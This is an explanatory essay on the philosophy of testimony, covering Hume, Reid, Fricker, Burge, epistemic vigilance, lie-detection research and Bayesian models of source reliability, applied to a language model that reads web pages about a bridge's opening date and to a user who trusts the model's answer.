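# How far AI systems should trust what they read on the web, and how far users should trust AI answers

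## The dispute over testimony and the two places where AI raises it

The epistemology of testimony is the philosophical study of when a person may believe something because somebody else has said it. Philosophers have mostly worked with human examples, such as witnesses, teachers and strangers who give directions. With an AI system that searches the web before answering, the question arises both when the system relies on what it reads and when a person relies on what the system writes.

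Suppose a user asks a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, what year the bridge in a small town opened. The model searches the web and reads three pages it has no information about: a hobbyist's blog, a hotel's list of local sights and an unsigned town history. All three give 1931. The model answers "1931", and the user believes it.

Whether the model may rely on the pages and whether the user may rely on the model are separate questions, and they can have different answers. The pages might be a good basis for the date even though the user, who has never checked anything this model wrote, has no good reason to believe the model. Or the user might know from long use that the model is nearly always right about dates, but this time it has copied a hotel's mistake. The philosophical dispute that bears on both questions is much older than computers, and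 it is easiest to follow with people in both roles.

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any statement offered as true from which someone may form a belief, in or out of court. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) lists a friend's remark, a newspaper report, a stranger's directions and a doctor's diagnosis as examples. Justification separates a belief held on adequate grounds from a guess, even if the belief turns out false or the guess true. A defeater is a reason that cancels or weakens justification.

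Defeaters differ in strength. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) separates strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that merely remove the right to assume she is trustworthy. If a witness was abroad on the day of the crime, that is strong evidence against his account of it. If he is the defendant's cousin, he may well be telling the truth, but the jury can no longer assume so. Such circumstances are far more common than strong evidence of untrustworthiness, so a right to trust that lapses whenever one is present applies much less often than a right that only strong evidence can remove.

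### Reductionism

Reductionists hold that a speaker's word does not by itself justify belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no unanswered reason for doubt (an "undefeated defeater"). The name comes from the idea that justification by testimony reduces to justification by perception, memory and inference. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, illustrates the standard picture with a speaker called Martha. The hearer has seen that she regularly tells the truth, remembers her record, and infers that she will continue to do so.

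The view is usually traced to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles* (1748), he argued that all our confidence in testimony comes from experience of people's truthfulness and of "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". We can't see in advance any connection between a report and an event, so we have to learn it from experience, as we do with causes and effects. How strongly we believe testimony should therefore depend on how often similar testimony has proved true. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other support only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. Hume also thought we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too violently.

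Hume argues that an unusual story is less credible whoever tells it, because our experience of how the world works then counts against our experience of how honest the witness is. He says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", even though the reports were true. Hume knew that someone who follows his rule perfectly will reject some truths.

Scholars disagree about how far the label "reductionist" fits Hume. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, keeps the label but argues that readers have misunderstood the regularities Hume relied on. On Faulkner's reading, these include facts about human nature, such as people's inclination to tell the truth and their shame when caught in a lie, and not only how often reports have matched the facts. Michael Welbourne, in *Is Hume really a reductivist?*, denies that Hume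 had a theory of testimony. He reads Hume as thinking that people naturally accept what they hear, and learn from experience when to be suspicious. The position that later philosophers attack under Hume's name is clear enough to discuss without settling this dispute.

Reductionism comes in two versions. Suppose a friend says he has a puppy. A global reductionist wants evidence that testimony in general is reliable, and would reason that most of what people say is true, so my friend probably has a puppy. A local reductionist wants evidence about this speaker on this occasion. For them, it is enough that my friend usually tells the truth about this sort of thing, regardless of how reliable other people are.

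Fricker, the best-known defender of the local version, carefully defines the trustworthiness that a hearer needs evidence of. On her definition, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent enough on the point that, if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. This has to be a fact about the speaker. If I have already seen my friend's puppy, I know he will be right if he says he has one, but I learn nothing from him. The hearer must therefore be able to have evidence of trustworthiness without already knowing whether the statement is true.

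A past record of accuracy is one source of such evidence. Fricker thinks a better one is the ordinary psychological understanding we use to work out why this person is saying this, here, to us. According to common sense, people are nearly always right about their own name, where they work or what they had for breakfast. On such subjects the hearer may presume that the speaker is competent, and on any subject she may presume that the speaker is sincere, provided she stays alert for signs to the contrary. (Philosophers who start from default trust and add a duty to keep watch reach a similar position.) On subjects where people often go wrong, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and situation. Fricker asks that the hearer always make some assessment, though it need not resemble a security service's vetting.

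### Anti-reductionism

Anti-reductionists drop the demand for positive reasons and require only that the hearer have no undefeated reason to think what the speaker says is false or unlikely. Philosophers call this a presumptive right, or default entitlement, to believe the speaker. The idea that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right is old. Fricker finds it in the Nyāya school of classical Indian philosophy.

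In the modern European debate, anti-reductionism goes back to Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume. *The Philosophy of Reid*, which reprints his *Inquiry* of 1764, describes two natural dispositions made to fit each other. Reid calls the tendency to speak the truth the principle of veracity. He says even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth. He calls the tendency to believe what others say the principle of credulity, and compares it with perception. A sensation leads the mind to believe in an object without argument, and an assertion leads it to believe what the speaker asserts in the same way. Later anti-reductionists conclude that if perception needs no prior proof of its reliability, neither does testimony.

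Reid accepted that the character of witnesses, their number, their lack of any stake in the matter and the impossibility of collusion can make testimony so strong that its natural authority is "very inconsiderable" by comparison. Hume gives a similar list. The two disagree about a hearer who has no such evidence. Hume's principle gives her no grounds for belief, whereas Reid's favours belief unless there is evidence against it.

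C. A. J. Coady, the Australian philosopher whose work from 1973 onwards did much to revive the subject, supports the presumptive right largely by arguing that reductionism cannot succeed. Fricker finds in his early work an implicit argument that people gain knowledge from what others tell them but generally cannot confirm for themselves that a given speaker is trustworthy, so their knowledge must rest on a right to trust without confirmation. She accepts that people gain knowledge this way, but disputes the claim that they cannot confirm a speaker's trustworthiness.

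The American philosopher Tyler Burge gives the most exact statement of the default in his 1993 article "Content Preservation". His Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2018) reports it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, entitles a person to accept a proposition that they understand and that someone presents as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to". An entitlement, for Burge, supports a belief even if the believer cannot state or defend that support. Because the reasons against acceptance must be "stronger", a faint doubt need not outweigh the entitlement. Graham takes presenting something as true to include a broad range of speech acts, not only flat assertion.

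Burge holds that the principle has an *a priori* basis, so it does not depend on evidence about how often people tell the truth. Roughly, a message that makes sense and is presented as true appears to come from a rational being, and truth is one of the aims of reason. A rational speaker needs some special motive to mislead; Burge remarks that "Lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness." The argument's weak point is that people often do have such a motive. Graham raises three doubts about the argument, though one could reject it and still keep the principle on other grounds.

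### Whether anyone has observed enough

Coady's main objection to the global version is that nobody could collect the evidence it requires. To establish that people generally speak the truth, someone would have to compare a great many reports with the facts, in history, medicine and biology as well as in daily life. Hardly anyone has checked for themselves how the blood circulates or where the continents lie. Asking other people does not help. If I confirm what Alice said by asking Bill, I need a reason to trust Bill, and if Carly vouches for Bill, I need a reason to trust Carly, so the chain either never ends or comes back to Alice.

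One reply is that ordinary life supplies more evidence than this suggests. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), develops this reply for a narrow class of cases, in which a stranger says a single sentence about an everyday subject and has little or no motive to deceive. People act on what they hear, so they tend to discover false reports. They also notice and remember false reports more than true ones, which makes testimony seem less reliable than it is. Hearers also know that liars risk their reputations, and they can dismiss a wildly implausible claim, such as a July snowstorm in Miami Beach, without knowing anything about the speaker.

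This is a fair answer for directions and sports scores, but it gets weaker for subjects where hearers are less likely to act on what they are told and notice errors. Most people also learned some of the background knowledge, such as how science or journalism punishes fraud, through testimony, so a strict global reductionist could not use it.

Fricker gives up the global project of proving testimony reliable without relying on any testimony. She agrees that it is hopeless, but denies that anything depends on it, since no one has to justify all beliefs based on testimony at once. A hearer can assess one speaker at a time, using everything else she knows, including what she once learned from others. Fricker adds that proving that testimony is generally reliable would be of little use. People are nearly always right on some subjects, and only sometimes or seldom right on others, so a hearer can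 learn almost nothing about a particular statement from their average reliability across subjects.

The local version also faces a shortage of evidence. Suppose a traveller who has just arrived in a foreign country asks a man in the street where her hotel is, and he says it is three blocks down the road. She knows almost nothing about him or about how honest people there usually are, yet most people would say that she may believe him. Some local reductionists answer that the setting gives her evidence, because the question is simple and the man has no obvious reason to lie. Fricker does not claim that evidence for trusting a speaker is always available. Where it is missing, she and the anti-reductionist disagree about whether the listener may believe the speaker. How to judge the example therefore depends on whether the traveller really has no evidence, or has some that she would find hard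 to put into words.

### Children

Reid thought children showed that trust does not come from reasoning and experience. If it did, it would grow with them, and small children would believe least. But credulity is "unlimited in children, until they meet with instances of deceit and falsehood", and experience then restrains it. A child who waited for evidence before believing anyone could never learn.

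This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but weaker evidence about whether trust is justified. An inborn disposition can still lead people astray, and a reductionist can accept that everyone starts by trusting and acquires reasons later. The modern form of the objection addresses justification directly. A three-year-old whose mother tells her there is milk in the fridge surely comes to know that there is, though she is too young to have checked her mother's record. If knowledge from testimony requires independent reasons, she does not know this, or most of what her parents have told her.

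In her 1994 reply, Fricker partly accepts the result. She calls young children simple trusters because they believe what they hear without being able to conceive that a speaker might be wrong. On her theory, people know something only if they can defend the belief, which simple trusters cannot do. She suggests that anyone who finds this too harsh may really be objecting to the link between knowledge and justification rather than to her account of testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her later work is gentler, requiring positive reasons from adults but not from children in the developmental phase.

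The exemption fits the intuitions, but it creates a double standard that needs some explanation. Perhaps a small child is exempt because she hears mostly from people who know her and wish her well. But then the excuse depends on the people around her and has little to do with her age, because a child handed over to liars would trust just as readily without that excuse.

### Gullibility

The standing objection to anti-reductionism is that it lets people believe too much. Patrizio (2024) describes Fred, who believes everything he hears, whatever the content, source or circumstances. Fred has no safeguard against false testimony, and his beliefs seem plainly unjustified. But his policy is a caricature of the presumptive right, because that right lapses when there is a defeater and Fred ignores defeaters.

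Better test cases contain no defeaters. One is a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, where the reader knows nothing for or against the writer. In another, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a man on his way home sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English, and it records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. He has no reason to think the report is false, but he also has no idea whether these creatures tell the truth, write fiction or use English words to mean what we mean. The presumptive right seems to permit belief in both cases, yet belief in either looks irrational.

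Fricker gives a general argument that underlies such examples. Common sense recognises that false statements are quite common, especially on some subjects. If a significant share of things of one kind lack a property, we can't infer that the next one has it just because it is of that kind. So the fact that someone has asserted something is not enough to infer that it is true, and Fricker calls a blanket right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

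An anti-reductionist can answer that the reader of the blog does have a defeater, because everyone knows that anonymous blogs are often wrong. This gives the right verdict, but the default now protects the reader only if she knows which kinds of source are often wrong, and that is much the sort of knowledge the reductionist wanted her to have in the first place. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the related worry that a default rule risks becoming empty if nothing limits what counts as a special reason for doubt. If every unfamiliar source triggered the exception, for example, the default would rarely apply.

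Reid answers that if people waited for proof before believing, most could not find reasons for "the thousandth part of what is told them". Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, sets out the resulting dilemma with four cases adapted from the philosopher John Greco. A police investigator questions a witness who may not cooperate, and a recruiter hears an applicant describe a previous job. A teacher tells her class that France is in Europe, and a parent tells a small child that there is milk in the fridge. A rule that requires the investigator and the recruiter to look for evidence seems to imply that the class and the child don't gain knowledge, but a rule that lets the children simply believe what they are told also lets the investigator do so.

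Greco distinguishes two functions of testimony. A hearer needs evidence when testimony brings new information into a community, as the investigator does, but not when it shares what the community already knows. Croce objects that the need for evidence then depends on where the community's borders lie. If the witness and the investigator are citizens of the same town, the witness is sharing what the town already knows, and the investigator no longer needs evidence. He thinks that reductionists and anti-reductionists can each handle all four cases without Greco's distinction. If he is right, ordinary examples will not decide between the two positions, and the choice has to depend on how each rule performs when the sources are strange, numerous or dishonest.

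### What each position asks of the model and the user

The rules below are the two camps' own, read literally and applied to the bridge that opened in 1931. They apply to a model's answer only if it counts as testimony, which is a separate question.

| Position | The model, reading three unknown pages | The user, reading the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Use the date only with evidence from outside testimony that testimony in general is reliable. A system that learned mostly from text will have little of it. | Believe the date only with the same general evidence. A record for this particular model is not required. |
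| Local reductionism | Use the date only with evidence that these writers are sincere and in a position to know when the bridge opened. | Believe the date only with evidence that this model is reliable on questions of this kind. |
| Anti-reductionism (Reid, Coady) | Use the date unless something about the pages or the date itself gives reason for doubt. | Believe the date unless something about the model or the answer gives reason for doubt. |
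| Burge's Acceptance Principle | Use any date that the pages present intelligibly as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. | Believe the answer on the same terms, without having to say why the model deserves trust. |

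## Trust by default with monitoring

An anti-reductionist may believe that the bridge opened in 1931 unless something gives her reason to doubt it. But a reason for doubt protects her only if she notices it, and she will miss most such reasons if she never looks for them. Several philosophers and psychologists therefore combine default trust with monitoring. The receiver believes what she hears or reads but stays alert to signs of error or deceit. Whether this is safer than simple trust depends on how well she monitors, and the evidence about humans is fairly discouraging.

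### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. A listener gains from a message if it is true and relevant, but a speaker gains if it has the effect she wants, true or not. Listeners who believed everything would therefore often lose by listening. Since people still communicate, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

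"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people stay vigilant even when nothing seems wrong, because a mechanism that was switched off could not recognise when it was needed. The paper compares this to walking through a crowd. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also track where they are going, mostly without being aware of it, and pay closer attention when somebody looks drunk or aggressive. On this view, understanding a message and assessing it start together. The listener interprets the message as if she were going to accept it, and accepts it if the assessment turns up no reason for doubt.

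An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seems to be evidence against such monitoring. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When they were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted each statement first and could reject it only afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

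In source vigilance, people judge a speaker's competence and goodwill. Both vary with the subject and the situation. Joan, for example, may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In one study, ratings of a face's trustworthiness after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that first impressions are stable, but they can still be wrong.

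Content vigilance means checking the message itself. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall some related beliefs, so noticing a conflict with one of them can take little extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Hardly anyone qualifies by that age, so both claims are unlikely to be true. If you don't trust Lucy, you reject what she says. If you trust her and were only guessing that Gil is a doctor, you change your mind about him. If you trust her and are also confident that he is a doctor, you have to stop and think about which belief to give up.

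This check depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who remembers that the town had only a ferry until the 1950s will question a claim that its bridge opened in 1931. A visitor who knows nothing about the town won't notice the error, because the date doesn't conflict with anything they believe.

A speaker who expects resistance can offer an argument, so that the listener need not rely on her word alone. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who co-wrote the article, think people reason mainly to persuade vigilant listeners and, as listeners, to decide when to be persuaded. In his later book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. He thinks that when people can't evaluate a message properly, they tend to reject whatever doesn't fit their existing views. If so, failures of vigilance lead people to reject true claims at least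 as often as they lead them to accept false ones.

### Monitoring as a requirement

Sperber and colleagues describe how people listen, whereas Fricker's local reductionism is about how they ought to listen. It requires the hearer to be disposed to notice any signs of untrustworthiness and respond to them. Fricker thinks an anti-reductionist cannot require this, because a right to trust is meant to free the hearer from checking. If the hearer must stay constantly alert, that is little different from having a duty to assess the speaker. So although Fricker also presumes in the speaker's favour, the hearer must still assess the speaker, and applies the presumption in doing so.

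Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, reply that anti-reductionists can require monitoring too. In a version that Sanford Goldberg published a year later, quoted by Grodniewicz in *Effective filtering*, a hearer is justified in accepting testimony if there are no undefeated good reasons against it and she accepted it through a process that would have responded to such reasons if there had been any. She only has to be on the lookout for such reasons, without actively searching for them, as a parent asleep in the next room is if they would wake when the baby cried.

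The two sides can therefore require exactly the same behaviour and still disagree about what supports the belief when monitoring finds nothing wrong. Fricker treats monitoring as a way of gathering evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, and the belief rests on that evidence. Goldberg holds that the belief rests on the speaker's word, and that monitoring is a condition of being entitled to rely on it. No experiment on what people accept could settle this, because hearers would accept the same statements under either account. Both accounts also face a problem if the monitoring would not detect a liar.

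Peter Graham treats monitoring as part of how testimony produces belief. In a 2010 article that Grodniewicz discusses, Graham argues that the function of reliably producing true beliefs belongs to understanding what people say combined with a filter that accepts some statements and rejects others, not to understanding alone. According to Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Graham's filter takes into account the speaker's record, the manner of presentation and the fit with what the hearer already believes. The hearer has a default right to beliefs that have come through this process, without having to produce evidence about the speaker.

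Jennifer Lackey, whose example of the aliens' notebook challenged the presumptive right, argues in *It Takes Two to Tango* that speaker and hearer must both contribute. The speaker must give reliable testimony, though she need not know that what she says is true, as Iizuka (2024) notes in *Taking It Not at Face Value*. A clerk who privately doubts a correct timetable can still pass on knowledge by reading it out. The hearer must have positive reasons for accepting the testimony, which the finder of the notebook lacks. On this view, a hearer cannot gain knowledge from an unreliable source, even if a perfect filter let the statement through, or from a reliable source she has no reason to trust.

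Christopoulos (2019), in *A Theory of Epistemic Trust and Testimony*, objects that Lackey and others who always require positive reasons to believe a speaker ask too much of everyday exchanges, such as asking a stranger whether the bus has gone. He would require reasons only when the setting is "unfriendly". He measures friendliness as how safe from error the setting seems to the hearer, divided by how much she has at stake. A bus passenger can simply believe the stranger, while a patient hearing a grave diagnosis needs reasons. Including the stakes is sensible, but the measure also depends on the hearer's judgment of how safe the setting is. If she judges this badly, she will trust without reasons in some of the places where she needs them most.

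### How well people detect lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, observers watch short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say after each clip whether the person told the truth. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, which Herbert quotes, drew on 384 research samples and found accuracy within a few percentage points of chance. Professionals and people who had long known the speaker did no better, and high-stakes lies were no easier to spot. Michaelian's *The evolution of testimony* cites a later survey by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, in which average accuracy was 54.25%.

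One reason is that liars show few signs of lying, and people look for the wrong ones. In a study across 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars avert their gaze. Vrij reviewed 46 studies of this supposed sign. Five found that liars look away more than truth-tellers, six found that they look away less, and 35 found no connection.

The psychologist Timothy Levine suggests that people detect lies slightly better than chance on average because a few liars are obvious to almost everybody and the rest are undetectable to almost everybody. Similarly, if a true-or-false exam has ten questions that everyone can answer and ninety that everyone has to guess, the class will average about 55%, however able the students are. This explanation would also explain why training and police experience help so little, and why observers differ much less in how well they spot lies than liars do in how easy they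 are to spot.

Fricker replied in 2016 that skill at detecting lies depends on the environment. Her example is Ella, a teenager whose friends seldom lie and do it badly, so she can always tell when they do. When she moves to a school full of practised liars, she no longer can. Laboratory tests with strangers may therefore reveal little about how well people detect lies among those they know. This is a fair point, but researchers have also tested couples, friends, and parents with their children. Grodniewicz reports that many of these studies found people less accurate but more confident than with strangers, and that the best results were no higher than 65%.

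A more important limitation is that the experiments test whether people can detect a lie from someone's face, voice or way of speaking. As Herbert accepts, it isn't clear how they could test whether people notice that a claim conflicts with what they already know. Readers of an unsigned web page have no face or voice to judge, so checking claims against what they already know matters more for them.

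Grodniewicz reviews research on that check too. While reading, people quickly reject claims that clash with obvious facts ("Soft soap is edible") or with what came just before, as when a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. The check is nearly useless against plausible falsehoods, such as the wrong opening date of a bridge. It is also faster than the assessment of the source. On Grodniewicz's model, the reader already believes a plausible statement by the time she considers who made it, and doubts about the source can only prompt her to revise that belief.

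Levine's truth-default theory describes how people cope despite this. They presume that others are honest until a trigger event makes them suspicious. The trigger may be an apparent motive to deceive, a dishonest manner, an incoherent message, a conflict with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Suspicion leads people to look for evidence, though it does not make them good at spotting lies. Most of the lies people discover come to light afterwards, through a confession or other evidence.

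Grodniewicz points out that people have to notice a trigger before it can have an effect, so they must do some low-level monitoring even when they trust by default. This brings Levine's view close to Sperber's. Michaelian disagrees, because he thinks the attention people need to follow a conversation is enough to notice somebody behaving very oddly. In his view, people start checking deliberately only then, which is rare, but the checking works well.

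### Why most testimony is true

Believing others works surprisingly well given how bad people are at catching liars, and Michaelian concludes that vigilance cannot be the main reason. He argues that the evidence in *Epistemic Vigilance* mostly shows that people try to detect deception, not that they succeed. In one experiment, children aged four and over inferred the opposite of what a puppet told them, but only after the experimenter had said that the puppet always lied. They could use information about a speaker's honesty, but the experiment did not test whether they could work out for themselves whether a speaker was honest.

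Michaelian thinks testimony is reliable mainly because lying is hard on the liar. Other people may punish her, and most people feel bad about lying. She also has to invent a consistent story, suppress the truth and watch how the listener reacts. Monitoring takes effort too, and close questioning is rude. If few people lie, it makes sense to trust by default and save that effort for the occasional case.

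Sperber answered in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. Grodniewicz adds that vigilance fails as a real-time filter, since it seldom stops a particular hearer from believing a particular falsehood, but works over the long run because some hearers sometimes find out, and speakers who get caught lose their reputations. Even rare detection can deter lying, much as occasional ticket inspections keep most passengers honest. Grodniewicz uses this to defend a strong anti-reductionism, the view that everyone may believe what others say by default, however poor their own skills at detecting falsehoods, because they take part in a practice that vigilance has made mostly honest.

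This dispute is partly about what "vigilance" means. Michaelian also counts punishment among the disadvantages of lying and agrees that people often discover lies later, but he calls later discovery ordinary sensitivity to evidence and reserves "vigilance" for detecting lies on the spot. The rest is a factual disagreement about how honest people would be if nobody ever checked.

A review by Johannes Abeler and colleagues combined 429 experiments in which more than 44,000 participants reported the result of a random draw, such as a die roll, and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The desire to be seen as honest depends on having an audience, which favours Sperber's view, while the desire to be honest favours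 Michaelian's. The experiments don't show how much of either desire comes from growing up among people who check. Grodniewicz also admits that the evidence for long-run effectiveness is weaker than the evidence against real-time detection.

Deterrence also works only where people discover errors and blame whoever made them. The philosopher Joseph Shieber points to well-known political forecasters who are often wrong and whose predictions hardly anyone checks. Anonymous authors are even harder to deter. And the threat of disgrace does more to prevent lies than honest mistakes, such as a hotel copying the wrong date from an old leaflet.

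### What a filter adds

If speakers are mostly honest, whatever the reason, monitoring may be unnecessary. Herbert compares trusting them to drawing from a jar with 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Someone who wants red marbles could inspect each one before taking it, but she would do well enough blindfolded. He argues that monitoring is reliable only where blind trust would be reliable too, so a philosopher who cares only about reliability has no reason to require monitoring. In Goldberg's example, Polyanna would believe people even if she had good reason not to. Her trust may still seem objectionable, but the objection would have to be that she is irrational rather than unreliable.

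A simple calculation shows when Herbert is right. Iizuka developed it for conversational AI, though it applies to any source. Suppose a source's statements are true with probability *a*. The receiver makes the right choice about a statement with probability *b*, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false.

She then believes a true statement with probability *ab*, because the statement has to be true and she has to recognise it. She believes a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), because the statement has to be false and she has to be taken in. The probability that a statement is true, given that she believes it, is the first of these figures divided by their sum, as Bayes' theorem requires:

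P(true given believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

In Iizuka's example, a source is right 60% of the time and a receiver judges its claims correctly 90% of the time. The proportion of accepted claims that are true is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93. A careful receiver can thus get quite reliable beliefs from a rather unreliable source. Herbert's claim fails in this case, because blind trust would be right only 60% of the time.

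The example depends on a receiver far better than the people in the lie-detection studies. With *b* at 0.54, the same source gives beliefs that are true only 64% of the time. Using a single number for both kinds of judgement is also unrealistic, because people accept far more than they reject, and so recognise truths more often than falsehoods. It is better to give each its own rate. Let *h* be the share of true statements that the receiver accepts, and *f* the share of false ones. The same reasoning gives:

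P(true given believed) = *ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

How much reliability a receiver gains by filtering depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*. If the two are equal, they cancel out and the result is *a*, so a receiver who accepts truths and falsehoods at the same rate gains no reliability, however many statements she rejects.

Suppose a source is right 90% of the time and a trusting receiver accepts 95% of truths and 80% of falsehoods. Out of 1,000 statements, she believes 855 of the 900 true ones and 80 of the 100 false ones. About 91.4% of what she believes is therefore true (855 of 935), compared with 90% if she believed everything. To gain those 1.4 percentage points, she rejects 45 truths along with 20 falsehoods. In an experiment with equal numbers of truths and lies, she would score 57.5%, which is better than average.

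| Source and receiver | *a* (and result of blind trust) | *h* | *f* | Share of beliefs that are true | Truths rejected per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor source, excellent filter | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 60 |
| Poor source, 54% accurate filter | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 276 |
| Good source, trusting receiver | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 45 |
| Source right half the time, same trusting receiver | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 25 |
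| Good source, very suspicious receiver | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 630 |

Herbert's claim holds for the trusting receiver. Her beliefs are reliable when the source is good and unreliable when it is bad, and her monitoring makes little difference in either case. The suspicious receiver in the last row is almost never wrong, but she misses 70% of the truths she is told. Mercier worries about this kind of failure, which measuring the reliability of her beliefs doesn't reveal.

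Anyone who defends trust by default with monitoring therefore needs to measure the source's reliability, *a*, for the kind of statement in question, and the receiver's ability to discriminate, which requires measuring *h* and *f* separately.

A single accuracy score is not enough to measure how well someone tells truths from lies, because it changes with the share of statements that are honest. Levine and colleagues showed this by editing recordings of truths and lies into sequences that were 75%, 50% or 25% honest. Observers scored best on the most honest sequence and worst on the least honest. The trusting receiver in the table would score 76% on the 75% honest sequence and 39% on the 25% honest one, even though her ability is the same.

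The rates *h* and *f* also have to be estimated from the kinds of true and false claims the receiver will meet. As Iizuka notes, a filter responds to features that tend to go with truth, not to truth itself. A reader who catches most scams full of spelling mistakes may still accept nearly every wrong date on a tidy page.

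## Calculating how much a report should change a belief

A filter either accepts a statement or rejects it, but a reader who reads that the bridge opened in 1931 can instead become somewhat more confident that it did. We can calculate how much her confidence should change with Bayes' theorem, which the filter formula also comes from.

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

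odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose a town history would give 1931 as the bridge's opening date with probability 0.8 if the bridge opened that year and 0.2 if it didn't, so the ratio is 4. A reader who had given the date a probability of 0.5 should now raise it to 0.8, and a reader who had given it 0.1 should raise it to about 0.31.

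How much a report should change a belief depends on how much more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A hotel's website may well be right that the view from its terrace is stunning, but the hotel would say so whatever the view. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and the website should barely change the reader's belief.

### Where to start with an unknown source

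To use the rule, the reader needs some idea of how reliable the page is, and in the bridge example she has no record for any of the three pages. A strict reductionist would start an unknown source at a ratio of 1, so that its reports don't change her belief until she has evidence that it is reliable. An anti-reductionist would start it above 1 without such evidence. Bayes' theorem doesn't settle this dispute between philosophers, because it covers only how to revise a starting estimate.

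A local reductionist may still be able to estimate a report's reliability from experience, without a default. If a reader has checked ten town histories and found nine of them right about dates, she can put the chance that the eleventh is right about dates at roughly nine in ten.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, show the problem with starting from a neutral view of a source. If a reader thinks a source is as likely to be wrong as right, its report doesn't change her belief in the claim. If she is also undecided about the claim, she learns nothing about the source either, so more reports would make no difference. Merdes and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that what people say is more often true than not, since communication would otherwise not be worthwhile. They add that this average is often of little use in judging a particular case,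 which was Fricker's complaint about global reductionism.

This is a good practical argument for some initial trust, but it applies only to a reader who has nothing except reports. A reader who can check some of them can start by doing that, and her initial estimate of the source's reliability soon makes little difference. Suppose one reader starts as if she had already seen the source be right twice and wrong once, an estimate of 0.67, and a sceptic starts as if it had been right once and wrong twice, an estimate of 0.33. If they check ten statements and find eight correct, their estimates become 0.77 and 0.69. After a hundred statements with eighty correct, the estimates are 0.80 and 0.79.

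The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that even a layperson can check specialists in this way. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone today can tell whether that is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has earned trust on questions that others still cannot check.

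### Judging the source by what it says

Often a source has no track record, so the reader can only judge it by how plausible its statements seem, while also letting those statements change her mind. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who doubts that vaccines cause autism and sees an acquaintance endorse the claim online. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought highly of him, to become slightly less sure of her own view as well.

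The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put this into a formula in 2003. In their model a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. Let *p* be the probability that the reader gives the claim beforehand, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *g* the probability that a source answering at random would assert the claim. After the source asserts it:

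P(claim is true) = *p*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*g*) / (*pr* + (1 − *r*)*g*)

P(source is reliable) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *r*)*g*)

The denominator is the total chance of hearing the claim, either from a reliable source because it is true or from a random one by luck. If *r* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 4, as in the bridge example. How much the report changes our estimate of the source's reliability depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

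| Probability of the claim before | Probability of the claim after | Probability that the source is reliable (0.60 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
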